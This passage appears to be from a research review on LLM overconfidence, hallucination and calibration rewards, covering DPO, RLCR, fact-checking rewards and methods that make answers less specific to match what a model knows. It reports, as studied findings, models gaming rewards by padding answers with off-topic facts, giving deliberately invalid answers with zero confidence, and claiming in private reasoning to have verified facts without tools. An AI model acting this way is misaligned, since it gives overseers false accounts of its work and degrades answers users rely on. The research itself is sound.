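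RLVR may also make a model's confidence less useful for telling right solutions from wrong ones. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, compared right and wrong solutions to the same maths problem and measured how often the model was more confident in the right one. As training went on, accuracy rose but this rate fell. They suggest that the model becomes more confident in all its solutions, right and wrong. Raising the temperature lowers confidence generally, but it doesn't restore the model's tendency to give right solutions higher confidence than wrong ones.

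These results are evidence against blaming raters for overconfidence in general, but training on their preferences could still add unsupported detail on top of the sharpening that any reward produces.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) comes closer to separating the causes by training one model, Qwen3 4B, on the same data from seven benchmarks, separately with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and DPO. After supervised fine-tuning, the ECE was 0.03 and the AUROC was 0.88. Reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy by making the model more accurate, but it did not fix the underlying calibration problem. This fits the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues that the type of loss matters. However, the starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment is better evidence that supervised fine-tuning can repair calibration than that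 the other methods damage it.

Supervised fine-tuning has a different problem that bears more directly on unsupported detail. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) found that a model hallucinates more as the share of facts it didn't already know rises in its fine-tuning data. For example, a contractor writing a fine-tuning reply might look up the Ostrey Bridge and include the correct date. The contractor has a source for the date, but the model can't look it up and may learn to produce an exact day whenever someone asks about an obscure bridge.

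*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes two findings that fit this account. Fine-tuned models answered unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers given to unfamiliar examples in the training data, and answers that a model had just learned became more likely even in unrelated contexts. If the first finding is general, a developer could use it by writing "1931" or "I don't know the day" in the examples beyond the model's knowledge. Preference training could cause the same harm as careless demonstrations if the chosen answers contain facts the model lacks, but Gekhman and colleagues did not test that.

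Part of the overconfidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed post-trained models a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The answer appeared either in the user's message or as the model's own earlier reply. The models were on average 16 to 27 points more confident when it appeared as their own, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. For individual models, the effect ranged from almost nothing (when the larger Llama stated a percentage) to 46 points (when the larger Qwen chose a phrase such as "very high").

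The answer's content, length and specificity stayed the same, so they can't explain the result. Presenting a chatbot's answer as the user's before asking about it may also be an easy remedy. The cause is less certain. In training conversations, the chatbot's replies are mostly good, so a model may learn that text in that position is usually right. Both supervised fine-tuning and preference training could teach this, and the experiment doesn't compare them.

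None of these published comparisons isolates the effect of the raters. An experiment could do so by training three copies of one fine-tuned model on the same questions, with the same algorithm and the same $\beta$. One copy would learn from raters' choices, another from an answer key and the third from random choices. If all three became equally overconfident, the optimization itself would be responsible. If the first copy began to give more specific dates than the others without becoming more accurate, the raters would be responsible for the added detail. The researchers would have to measure specificity separately, because none of the calibration tests above would detect a shift from "1931" to "14 May 1931".

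### Errors and abstention in 2026

Outside researchers can't repeat the GPT-4 comparison on the newest commercial models, because only the developers have the versions from before post-training. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe OpenAI's 2023 report as an exception that later releases didn't follow. The 2026 figures therefore come from finished models, and they show how much overconfidence remains but not where it came from.

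*Wrong with Confidence* reports on five open-weight models queried in May 2026. Each of the 142 factual questions had a complete version and a version missing a key detail. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The second version doesn't identify the chief, so any specific answer is unsupported, even if it matches the answer key. The table gives percentages, and the two error rates cover only the questions a model tried to answer.

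| Model | Asked for the missing detail or declined | Wrong, complete question | Wrong, detail missing | Wrong answers with no hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 33.1 | 41.7 | 60.0 | 80.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 32.4 | 38.6 | 50.0 | 60.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 31.7 | 40.0 | 55.7 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 35.9 | 34.5 | 50.5 | 71.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 35.2 | 40.7 | 43.5 | 82.5 |

The models answered about two thirds of the questions that lacked a key detail, but they mentioned the gap or said what they had assumed in only 27 of those 471 answers. Wrong answers to these questions contained a hedge about as often as wrong answers to complete questions (27% and 22%), so readers had almost no way to tell from the wording that the model had guessed what the question was about.

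When the question was complete, the models declined less than 2% of the time and got 39% of their answers wrong. That error rate is probably higher than in ordinary use because many of the questions test common misconceptions or specialist knowledge, a few refer to answer options that the models weren't given, and the researchers turned reasoning off or to its lowest setting. The low rate of declining is harder to attribute to these conditions, and it agrees with the benchmark results of Kalai and colleagues, in which models also abstained too rarely when told the penalty for an error.

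Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that training can't easily remove such errors. They think models have become more accurate on factual questions mainly because they contain more facts, and much less because they have become better at distinguishing questions they can answer correctly from those they can't. They reviewed published attempts to separate right answers from wrong ones by the model's confidence, and found AUROC values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85.

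They simulate a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its errors to 5% by declining the questions it is least confident about, the model would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still lose about 28%, and the loss falls below 5% only when the AUROC reaches 0.95. Restoring the calibration GPT-4 had before post-training would therefore leave many confident errors.

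The claim about progress is less secure than the arithmetic because Yona and colleagues collected their AUROC values from different models and tests, which can't show a trend. An older figure supports the claim. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained their largest model to predict whether it could answer a trivia question, and it reached an AUROC of 0.86 on questions of the same kind. The figure was usually lower on unfamiliar tasks. Larger models don't seem to have improved much on that in the four years since, although the newer tests are harder because they ask about rarer facts.

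Yona and colleagues also plotted results from SimpleQA Verified, a benchmark of short factual questions. Most leading models declined few questions and made many errors. The models that made fewer errors declined far more often and gave fewer right answers, and no model combined high accuracy with few errors. Models with similar knowledge can evidently differ in how they trade right answers against errors, which suggests that how often a chatbot guesses depends partly on what its developers reward.

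## Training rewards for truth and accurate confidence

Instead of relying on raters to notice errors, developers can have a program check an answer's claims and reward the model for those that pass. This can teach the model to pad its answers with irrelevant facts. Developers can also ask the model how sure it is and reward it for stating an accurate probability, but the model can still include an unsupported detail and give it a low probability.

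### Checking the claims in a long answer

A biography might contain twenty facts and five mistakes, so marking the whole answer right or wrong is a poor measure of its accuracy. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 split each answer into short claims, such as a person's year of birth. Another model then checked each claim against Wikipedia. The answer's score, or FActScore, was the share of its claims that Wikipedia supported. The researchers sampled several answers to each prompt and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the chosen one. They then trained with DPO, the same algorithm as in preference training, but with a fact-checking program in place of the rater.

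They also tried a version that needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, a language model answered it 20 times, and the claim's score was the share of answers that matched the most common one. For the Ostrey Bridge, the full date would score poorly and the year alone would score 1. One weakness is that a claim can score well when the answers agree with each other but not with the claim.

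The table shows the average number of facts in biographies by Llama 2 7B.

| Version | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on biographies | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70% |
| Llama 2 Chat (Meta's RLHF version) | 19.0 | 6.4 | 75% |
| Tuned with Wikipedia scores | 17.1 | 2.0 | 90% |
| Tuned with consistency scores | 11.3 | 2.1 | 85% |
| Llama 2 Chat, then tuned with Wikipedia scores | 19.9 | 4.1 | 83% |

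Tuning with Wikipedia scores added correct facts and removed most of the wrong ones, so the model did not become more accurate just by saying less. People who checked a similar pair of Llama 1 models against Wikipedia also found that accuracy rose, from 58% to 85%. The comparison with Llama 2 Chat is less fair, because the tuned models were trained on biographies and Meta trained the chat model for general conversation. All the subjects were well known and had Wikipedia pages, so the test provides little evidence about accuracy on obscure facts.

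### Better answers that made a model worse

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, found that training a model to prefer more accurate answers can make it less accurate. They gave Llama 2 7B a search tool, which raised the share of supported claims in its biographies from 39% to 55%. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer these biographies to those it wrote without the tool. Without the search tool, the trained model made 34.9 false claims per biography, up from 23.7 before DPO, and 12.7 true ones, down from 13.5.

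Gekhman and colleagues linked hallucination to unfamiliar facts in supervised fine-tuning, and this experiment extends the problem to preference training. The chosen biographies contained facts that the model didn't have, so it apparently learned to supply such facts whether or not it knew them. Even if a rater looks up every date, training on their preferences could therefore lead to unsupported detail when the chosen answers come from a writer who knows more than the model. The pilot used one small model and changed the facts, wording and length of the answers together. But length alone doesn't easily explain the result, since the model made about ten more claims and got fewer of them right.

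When Lin and colleagues instead used FActScore to choose among the model's own biographies, false claims fell from 21.8 to 20.7 and true ones rose from 13.4 to 15.4. Their full method, FLAME, extends this approach to general training of Llama 2 70B. It identifies requests that need factual answers, trains on the model's own answers to them, and adds answer pairs chosen for accuracy. FLAME raised FActScore by 5.6 points over standard training, and an LLM judge preferred its answers to those from standard training 51.2% of the time. Lin and colleagues also report that standard rewards often favour longer, more detailed answers, which leads the model to make more false claims.

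### Why precision alone rewards saying less

Precision is the share of an answer's claims that are correct. Suppose an answer makes $T$ claims, of which $F$ are correct. Adding another claim with probability $p$ of being correct raises expected precision only if

$$\frac{F+p}{T+1} > \frac{F}{T}, \quad\text{that is, if } p > \frac{F}{T}.$$

If every claim in an answer so far is certain, adding a doubtful one lowers the answer's expected precision. A model rewarded only for precision would therefore do best to state the one fact it was surest of and stop.

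In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.1 8B to generate ten answers to each prompt, kept the most precise one, and fine-tuned the model on the answers they kept. Averaged over six tests, precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

Next they trained this model with GRPO, using a checker called VeriScore. It extracts the claims that someone could verify, searches Google for evidence, and has a language model decide whether the evidence supports each claim. The reward for a properly formatted answer was

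$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}(\text{a judge prefers it to the original model's answer}).$$

The first term is approximately precision, the second rewards detail with diminishing returns, and the third adds $\mu$ if the starting model, acting as judge, prefers the new answer to its own. The table gives the averages for different weights. The last column shows how often GPT-4o, a stronger judge used only for testing, preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

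| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail ($\lambda=0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and judge ($\mu=0.1$) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda=0.01$, $\mu=0.1$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
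| All three ($\lambda=0.1$, $\mu=0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Surprisingly, the precision reward did not shorten answers. The number of supported claims rose even without a reward for detail. One likely reason is the extra 1 in the denominator, which means one correct claim scores 0.5 and nine score 0.9. The model therefore didn't need a reward for detail to keep it from saying too little, and Chen and colleagues left it out of their main model, which used the precision reward and the judge.

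Rewarding detail also let a model score well by adding correct but irrelevant facts. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Because such answers are precise and detailed but mostly off topic, GPT-4o's preference fell to 36.9% when the reward covered only precision and detail.

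Suppose 30 of the 45 claims in an answer are supported. This reward's precision term then makes a new claim worth adding only if it has at least a 65% chance of being correct. The larger detail weight, $\lambda=0.1$, lowers that threshold to about 57%. "14 May 1931" has only a 15% chance of being correct, so chatbots trained this way should leave out the day, as long as the checker detects that the web doesn't support it.

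An example from the study shows a similar change. Asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the original model said that a John Watts had founded it on 26 April 1738. The trained model gave only the year 1736 and named no founder. But in its private reasoning, it claimed to have verified the hospital's address before, although it had no search tool. The checker scored only the final answer, so it could not penalize this claim.

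The main model still made almost 11 unsupported claims per answer, and the study used no human fact-checkers. Scores can also depend heavily on the checker. In *Mask-DPO* (2025), a newer method scored 77.5% with one checker and the approach of Tian and colleagues scored 56.8%, but with FActScore they scored 25.6% and 22.7%.

### A reward that makes honesty the best policy

A checker can also reward a model for accurately stating how likely its answer is to be right. This requires a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score for stating the true probability. The best-known example is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

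Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined this score with the usual reward for correct answers. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model gives an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c-(q-c)^2.$$

A correct answer earns $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. If the answer has probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is

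$$p\big(1-(1-q)^2\big)-(1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq-q^2 = p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

The last term penalizes any stated confidence other than $p$, so the expected reward peaks at $q=p$, where it equals $p^2$. Because $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

Suppose the answer key for the bridge requires the exact day, and the model's best guess has a 15% chance of being right. Under RLCR, the average reward for giving that guess is 0.0225 if the model states 15% confidence and about −0.62 if it states 95%. Declining to answer and stating zero confidence gets a reward of 0. RLCR therefore gives the model a reason to include the day and admit that it is probably wrong, rather than leave it out.

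The reward for correctness is essential because a model trained on the Brier term alone could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, its accuracy fell to zero.

Some scoring rules cause the same problem even with a reward for correctness. The logarithmic rule gives $\log q$ for a correct answer and $\log(1-q)$ for a wrong one. With one point added for correctness, an honest model expects

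$$p+p\log p+(1-p)\log(1-p).$$

This is negative for any $p$ between 0 and about 0.65. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so it beats an honest guess with a 50% chance of being right. In a toy game with five options, a model trained with this logarithmic reward learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, while one trained with the Brier version was right 34.4% of the time. This failure did not occur on a realistic set of questions, where the logarithmic version was only slightly less accurate and less well calibrated. The risk of this failure is probably greatest where most answers are guesses.

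### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions, so the model often had to answer without enough evidence. They compared RLCR with ordinary RLVR on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions not used in training.

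| Test | Accuracy: RLVR | Accuracy: RLCR | ECE: RLVR | ECE: RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Average of six unfamiliar tests | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| TriviaQA | 62.2% | 60.8% | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| SimpleQA | 12.4% | 12.1% | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| CommonsenseQA | 90.8% | 91.3% | 0.09 | 0.30 |

RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA and had little effect on accuracy. The model's stated confidence also became somewhat better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC rising from 0.50 to 0.69. Prompting the RLVR model to analyse its own uncertainty lowered its calibration error only to 0.34, which suggests that most of the improvement came from the reward.

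The gain carried over only partly to unfamiliar questions. On SimpleQA, the RLCR model was right 12% of the time, and its average confidence was about 46% if its calibration errors were all due to overconfidence. On CommonsenseQA, it was right 91% of the time, and its average confidence was about 61% if its calibration errors were all due to underconfidence. The model seems to have adjusted its confidence too little when questions became much harder or easier. RLVR was better calibrated on CommonsenseQA, but Damani and colleagues point out that it stated 85% to 100% confidence on every test, which happened to suit an easy test.

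One SimpleQA question asked who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The correct answer is Annick Bricaud. The RLVR model's answer was Laurence C. Smith, with 100% confidence. The RLCR model's answer was a "Dr. David W. Schiedek", with 25% confidence and a note that this was not a well-known figure in oceanography. The note and the low confidence are an improvement for a reader who sees them, but the answer is still a specific name that nothing supports.

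### Training the confidence and leaving the answer alone

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, used the logarithmic rule safely by separating the two tasks. Their model first writes an answer, then states its confidence from 0 to 10. Training rewards only the confidence and leaves the answer unchanged, so the model can't gain by answering badly on purpose. The expected reward is $p\log q+(1-p)\log(1-q)$, which also peaks at $q=p$. The logarithmic rule penalizes a nearly certain mistake much more severely than the Brier score does. The penalty grows without limit as $q$ approaches 1, so the researchers capped it.

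On TriviaQA, the ECE of Llama 3 8B fell from 0.35 to 0.02 and its AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63%. In the same comparison, PPO-M and PPO-C, which match confidence to approval instead of correctness, had ECEs of 0.33 and 0.36. This supports the idea that a reward for confidence must depend on whether the answers are correct. The model trained on TriviaQA also improved on medical exam questions, where its ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.11. On CommonsenseQA, its ECE barely changed (0.28 to 0.29), although its AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

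It isn't clear whether training the answer and the confidence together works better. Damani and colleagues trained only the confidence of an RLVR model, using the Brier score, and got an ECE of 0.08 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.03 for RLCR, which trains both. But the two runs began from different models, and the researchers suspect that the RLVR model was a poor starting point. One advantage of training only the confidence is that a developer can add it to a finished model without changing its answers.

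### Matching the model's own uncertainty

These rewards compare confidence with the truth. However, in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) mainly reward a match between stated confidence and the model's own consistency. The model attaches a confidence to each sentence, and training compares this number with how often other sampled answers agree. If the model answers 14 May and 15% of the samples agree, it should state about 15%. If it always gave the same false date, it should state 100%, so confidence that matches the model's consistency can still mislead. To limit this, the reward also includes terms for accuracy and for calibration against the truth.

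The new element is metacognitive feedback, which rewards the model for judging its own performance well. Let $F_{\text{gold}}$ be the share of sentences whose stated confidence is close enough to the model's consistency, and $F_{\text{pred}}$ the model's own estimate of how well the two match. The quality of this self-judgement is

$$Z=1-(F_{\text{pred}}-F_{\text{gold}})^2.$$

If an answer's confidence is more faithful than average for its group, training multiplies the extra credit for faithfulness by $1+Z$.

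Liu and colleagues measure how well stated confidence matches consistency on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over ten datasets. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.60 at first, 0.77 after ordinary reinforcement learning with the same rewards, and 0.84 with metacognitive feedback. For Qwen3 8B, the figures were 0.54, 0.51 and 0.83. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even with prompts designed to help them.

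The gains are large, but their cause is less certain. $Z$ is usually close to 1. If a model predicts 0.5 and the true figure is 0.8, the multiplier is still 1.91, compared with 2 for a perfect judgement. The ordinary run had no multiplier, so comparing the two runs can't separate the effect of better self-judgement from the effect of giving faithfulness almost twice the weight.

### From numbers to sentences

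The experiments with RLCR and *Rewarding Doubt* measured the confidence numbers that models stated, but did not test whether the models also began to hedge in ordinary prose. People who ask when a bridge opened rarely want a probability beside every sentence. If a chatbot states its confidence only when prompted to, it may still answer "It opened on 14 May 1931" without any sign of doubt.

To deal with this, Liu and colleagues map each confidence score to a set of suitable hedges, and a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then rewrites the answer to include them. The wording matched the models' consistency about as well as the numbers had (0.82 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen). People preferred these hedges to those from an earlier fine-tuning method in at least 95% of comparisons on each of four qualities, including naturalness and helpfulness. Another model can therefore turn accurate numbers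 into accurate words, but the experiment doesn't show that the trained model would choose such words by itself.

The rewriting step also lets developers adapt hedges to different readers without retraining, which could help with the differences between English and Japanese that Rathi and colleagues found. However, it changes only how sure the answer sounds, so a rewritten reply might still give an exact date, as in "It may have opened on 14 May 1931".

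### Questions without an answer key

Training for accurate confidence is easiest when a program can mark each answer. *Rewarding Doubt* used trivia with known answers, and RLCR used short factual answers and maths. Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest that an LLM judge or a reward model trained on human preferences could mark answers to other questions, but this could bring back the original problem. If the judge accepted 14 May because it sounded right, the model would get a higher reward for stating high confidence in that date.

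For factual questions, searching the web is a better substitute, but it takes a lot of computing power. Chen and colleagues cut the time to check an answer from about two minutes to under five seconds, but the checker needed 32 high-end GPUs, as many as they used to update the model. The checker would also mark a correct date as unsupported if the only record were in a county archive. That mistake is tolerable when the aim is to reduce unsupported detail, because a chatbot that has never had access to the archive has no grounds for stating the date.

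The answer key can encourage too much detail, as in the RLCR example, where it required the exact day. A reward cannot favour an answer that gives just the year unless the key or the checker accepts a less specific answer as true.

### Combining these rewards with preferences

Later preference training could also undo the improvement. Tian and colleagues applied factuality tuning to a model that had already been through RLHF, which cut wrong facts per biography from 6.4 to 4.1. They didn't test the opposite order and left open how best to combine the two. This risk is plausible for stated confidence, because a biased reward model like those Leng and colleagues tested could reverse the effect of RLCR, at least if some training prompts ask for a confidence rating.

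Developers can avoid the question of order by using both rewards at once. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, adding the judge's preference to the precision reward lowered precision by only 1.6 points and raised GPT-4o's preference from 43.5% to 54.4%. This suggests that a preference reward does little damage when a fact checker scores the same answers.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also combines the two, with a checklist of facts prepared before training, a preference reward model and a length penalty meant to keep answers concise. A developer who adds a length penalty should also check calibration after training, because Lamparth and colleagues' strongest penalty made calibration worse.

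## Answering only as precisely as the model's knowledge allows

A chatbot that knows the year the Ostrey Bridge opened but not the day can answer "1931" instead of giving a hedged guess or declining to answer. Answer keys that require the exact day give no credit for "1931", so researchers first had to change the key.

### An answer key with several right answers

Yona and colleagues, who reported ChatGPT's three different birthdays for Mark Bils, built a test called GRANOLA-EQ that gives credit for less specific answers. It has 12,452 questions, each with a list of correct answers ordered from most to least specific. For "Where was Fiona Lewis born?" the list is Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England. An answer counts as accurate if it matches anything on the list. A separate informativeness score gives 1 for the most specific answer, less for each step down the list, and nothing for a wrong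 answer or "I don't know".

They also proposed a way to produce such answers, Decoding with Response Aggregation (DRAG). The model answers the same question several times, and a language model then writes the most specific answer consistent with all the replies. From the three birthdays for Bils, it should produce "1958". If the replies have nothing meaningful in common, the output is "I don't know".

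With DRAG, accuracy was almost 20 points higher when the key accepted less specific answers than when it required the exact one. Ordinary answers gained only about 5 points because they were rarely vague enough to benefit. Much of the 20-point gain comes from the scoring, since the exact-answer key would mark every "1958" wrong. The change in errors is a better measure of improvement. Google's PaLM 2-M got half of the questions wrong with ordinary answers and 35% to 37% wrong with DRAG or with methods that let it decline. With DRAG, however, it declined only 7% of the questions, compared with 20% under one of the other methods.

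For rarely viewed subjects, accuracy on exact answers fell steeply, but accuracy on the full list levelled off. Yona and colleagues conclude that models often know something general about obscure subjects. They also warn that general answers are easier to guess, as when a model says "Russia" because a person's name sounds Russian, so some of the apparent knowledge may be guesswork.

### Excess precision without any raters

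Language models can start giving too much detail before preference training. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, tested the Pythia models, which have had only pretraining. The models' training text is public, so the researchers could check that it contained the real people and companies in their test and almost never contained the invented ones.

A simple classifier could use the models' internal activity to distinguish real names from invented ones, with an AUROC above 0.90 for models with more than 2 billion parameters. The models made little use of this information in their answers. When asked to complete a sentence such as "Allan Peiper was born in", they usually named a specific place, whether the person was real or invented. The smaller models gave general endings a higher probability than specific ones, but the larger models favoured specific endings,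 even when the specific ending was wrong and the general one was right.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the general endings included phrases such as "his hometown", which rarely end such sentences in ordinary writing and are uninformative. Still, no rater had judged these models, so raters can't be the only source of excess precision. Results from Pythia can't show whether preference training would have strengthened or weakened the tendency.

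### Selective abstraction

DRAG works on a question with one short answer. A biography contains dozens of claims, and a model may be sure of some and unsure of others. Goren and colleagues deal with this through selective abstraction, which works as follows:

1. The model writes its answer as usual.
2. It splits the answer into short claims, each with one piece of information.
3. It states its confidence in each claim.
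4. For each claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of less specific versions, ending with no claim at all, and states its confidence in each version.
5. It keeps the most specific version whose confidence is above the threshold.
6. It joins the chosen versions into a readable text.

Suppose the threshold is 85%, and the model gives "14 May 1931" 15% confidence, "May 1931" 25% and "1931" 97%. It would shorten the date to "1931" and leave the rest of the answer unchanged.

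Goren and colleagues use their measure of specificity to calculate how much information survives. If $N$ is the number of people in the Wikidata database and $n$ the number who fit the claim, its information is

$$I = 1-\frac{\log n}{\log N}.$$

Wikidata lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28, so the vaguer claim keeps about 70% of the information.

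They then plotted the share of unsupported claims against the information kept at every threshold, and used the area under the curve to measure overall error. Compared with deleting doubtful claims, selective abstraction reduced this area by an average of 20.68% on biographies and 13.24% on LongFact, a set of questions that call for long answers. The largest reduction was 35.61%, for GPT-5.2's biographies. Selective abstraction improved by only 7% and 8% on a simpler method, in which the model revises each doubtful claim without first writing a series of versions, so simple rewriting may provide much of the benefit.

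The method relies on the model's stated confidence, which is often too high. A developer can partly correct for this by choosing the threshold using prompts whose claims a fact-checker has marked. In Goren and colleagues' tests, the error rate on new prompts was usually close to the target. A higher threshold helps if the stated confidence is too high for every claim, but it can't filter out a false claim whose stated confidence is as high as that of the true ones.

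A high threshold can also leave an answer with very little content. In one answer giving advice after a disagreement, a threshold of 75% produced the sentence "Your friend may be experiencing an emotion."

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, found that making claims vaguer had a much smaller advantage over deleting them. They edited GPT-5.4's answers to all 2,280 LongFact prompts, using a separate program to estimate how well the evidence supported each claim. A supported claim scored 1 if unchanged and 0.6 if made vaguer, an unsupported claim scored −1, and a deleted claim scored 0. The average score was 0.846 with no editing, 0.902 with deletion, and 0.913 when the program could also choose a vaguer version. Withholding whole answers lowered the average to 0.607.

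The gain is small because the evidence already supported 92% of the original claims, which left little excess precision to remove. Judging from the published totals, the program made only about 260 of the 11,705 claims vaguer.

### What a guarantee covers

In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) offer a statistical guarantee. They drew 100 answers to each question from Llama 3 8B and grouped those with the same meaning. Starting with the most common answer, they added similar answers to form larger and larger sets. GPT-4o wrote a claim to cover each set, and larger sets needed vaguer claims. They then used questions with known answers to decide how many of the 100 answers the claim must cover.

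The guarantee is that, with high probability over the choice of those known questions, the average error rate on new questions of the same kind will stay below a chosen limit. It doesn't ensure that any single answer is true or that the answers are useful. Jiang and colleagues also trained a model to rewrite claims in this way. When they asked for moderate confidence, it changed a birth date of 8 May 1994 to "1994". When they asked for higher confidence, it said the man was born on a day "that is not a typical or common birthdate".

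In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) let the user choose what share of a biography's facts should be correct. To create training examples, they took a model's own biographies and deleted the facts it was least sure of until the rest met the target. They then fine-tuned Mistral 7B on these examples. The method doesn't guarantee that a biography will meet the target, and the trained model usually missed it. 18.7% of its biographies met a target of 80%, 12.6% met 90%, and 23.6% met 100%. Before training, the shares meeting those targets under the same instruction were 14.8%, 3.8% and 0%. Because the method deletes facts instead of making them vaguer, deleting a doubtful "14 May 1931" would also remove the year, unless the year appeared as a separate fact.

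### Training on a model's agreement with itself

Most of these methods need several extra steps for every answer. In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, Ellinger and Groh (2026) instead trained models to choose the right level of detail the first time. Their main questions were about when and where 1,640 well-known people were born and died.

Ellinger and Groh asked each model every question 20 times and looked for the most specific answer that at least 16 of the replies supported. If the replies gave different days but 18 of them gave the year 1879, the training answer was "1879". If fewer than 16 replies agreed even on a century or a continent, the training answer was "I don't know". They then rewrote the model's own replies to give that answer and used them for supervised fine-tuning.

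Each model therefore had its own training set. Answers from Gemma 4 31B, the largest of the four, agreed on the exact day for 1,318 questions, while those from LFM2.5 1.2B, the smallest, did so for only 89. The target depends on whether a model's answers agree, regardless of whether they are correct, so training would preserve a consistent error.

For the small part of the training data that came from GRANOLA-EQ, Ellinger and Groh tested recognition instead. They compared each correct answer with 20 wrong ones of the same kind and used the most specific answer that the model rated above all 20, provided that every less specific correct answer also passed this test.

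Cohen, Biswas and de Melo (2025), in *InFact*, had trained models in nearly the opposite direction. According to Ellinger and Groh, one stage of that training replaced a model's correct but general answers with more specific ones from the answer key, and its wrong answers with refusals. The models' answers became more informative, but the added detail came from the key, so this approach risks the problem Gekhman and colleagues found, in which a model learns to state facts it doesn't know.

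### What a day and a year are worth

To judge whether an answer is too vague, Ellinger and Groh need to put a value on precision. They start from a period of 1,000 years and measure how far an answer narrows it. If an answer leaves a period of $w$ years, a correct one is worth

$$G=\frac{\log(1000/w)}{\log(1000\times 365)}.$$

A correct answer scores 1 if it gives the day, 0.73 for the month, 0.54 for the year, 0.36 for the decade and 0.18 for the century. A wrong answer scores −1 however vague it is, and "I don't know" scores 0.

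Suppose a model has a 30% chance of naming the right day and a 95% chance of naming the right year. The expected scores are

$$0.30\times 1-0.70\times 1=-0.40 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.95\times 0.539-0.05\times 1\approx 0.46.$$

For the Ostrey Bridge, giving the year has an expected score of 0.54. Giving the day, which has a 15% chance of being right, has an expected score of −0.70, which is worse than giving no answer. If the model is certain of the year, naming the day has a higher expected score only when the chance of getting it right is above 77%.

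These values suit some users better than others. Someone planning an anniversary needs the day, but the decade may be enough for someone checking whether the bridge is older than a nearby factory. Ellinger and Groh acknowledge that a fixed scale and a fixed penalty do not account for such differences.

### Three clear gains and one mixed result

The table shows results for people who did not appear in the training data. The fixed limit makes every date from the untrained model equally vague, for example by keeping only the year. Ellinger and Groh chose the limit that scored best on the test itself, which gives the fixed limit an advantage.

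| Model | Correct dates, before → after training | Score on dates, before → after | Score on dates with fixed limit | Score on places, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | 13.8% → 56.0% | −0.74 → 0.03 | 0.03 | −0.34 → 0.10 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 38.4% → 69.5% | −0.24 → 0.30 | 0.15 | −0.12 → 0.05 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 61.0% → 70.1% | 0.20 → 0.38 | 0.29 | −0.19 → 0.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.0% → 62.6% | −0.03 → 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.19 → 0.17 |

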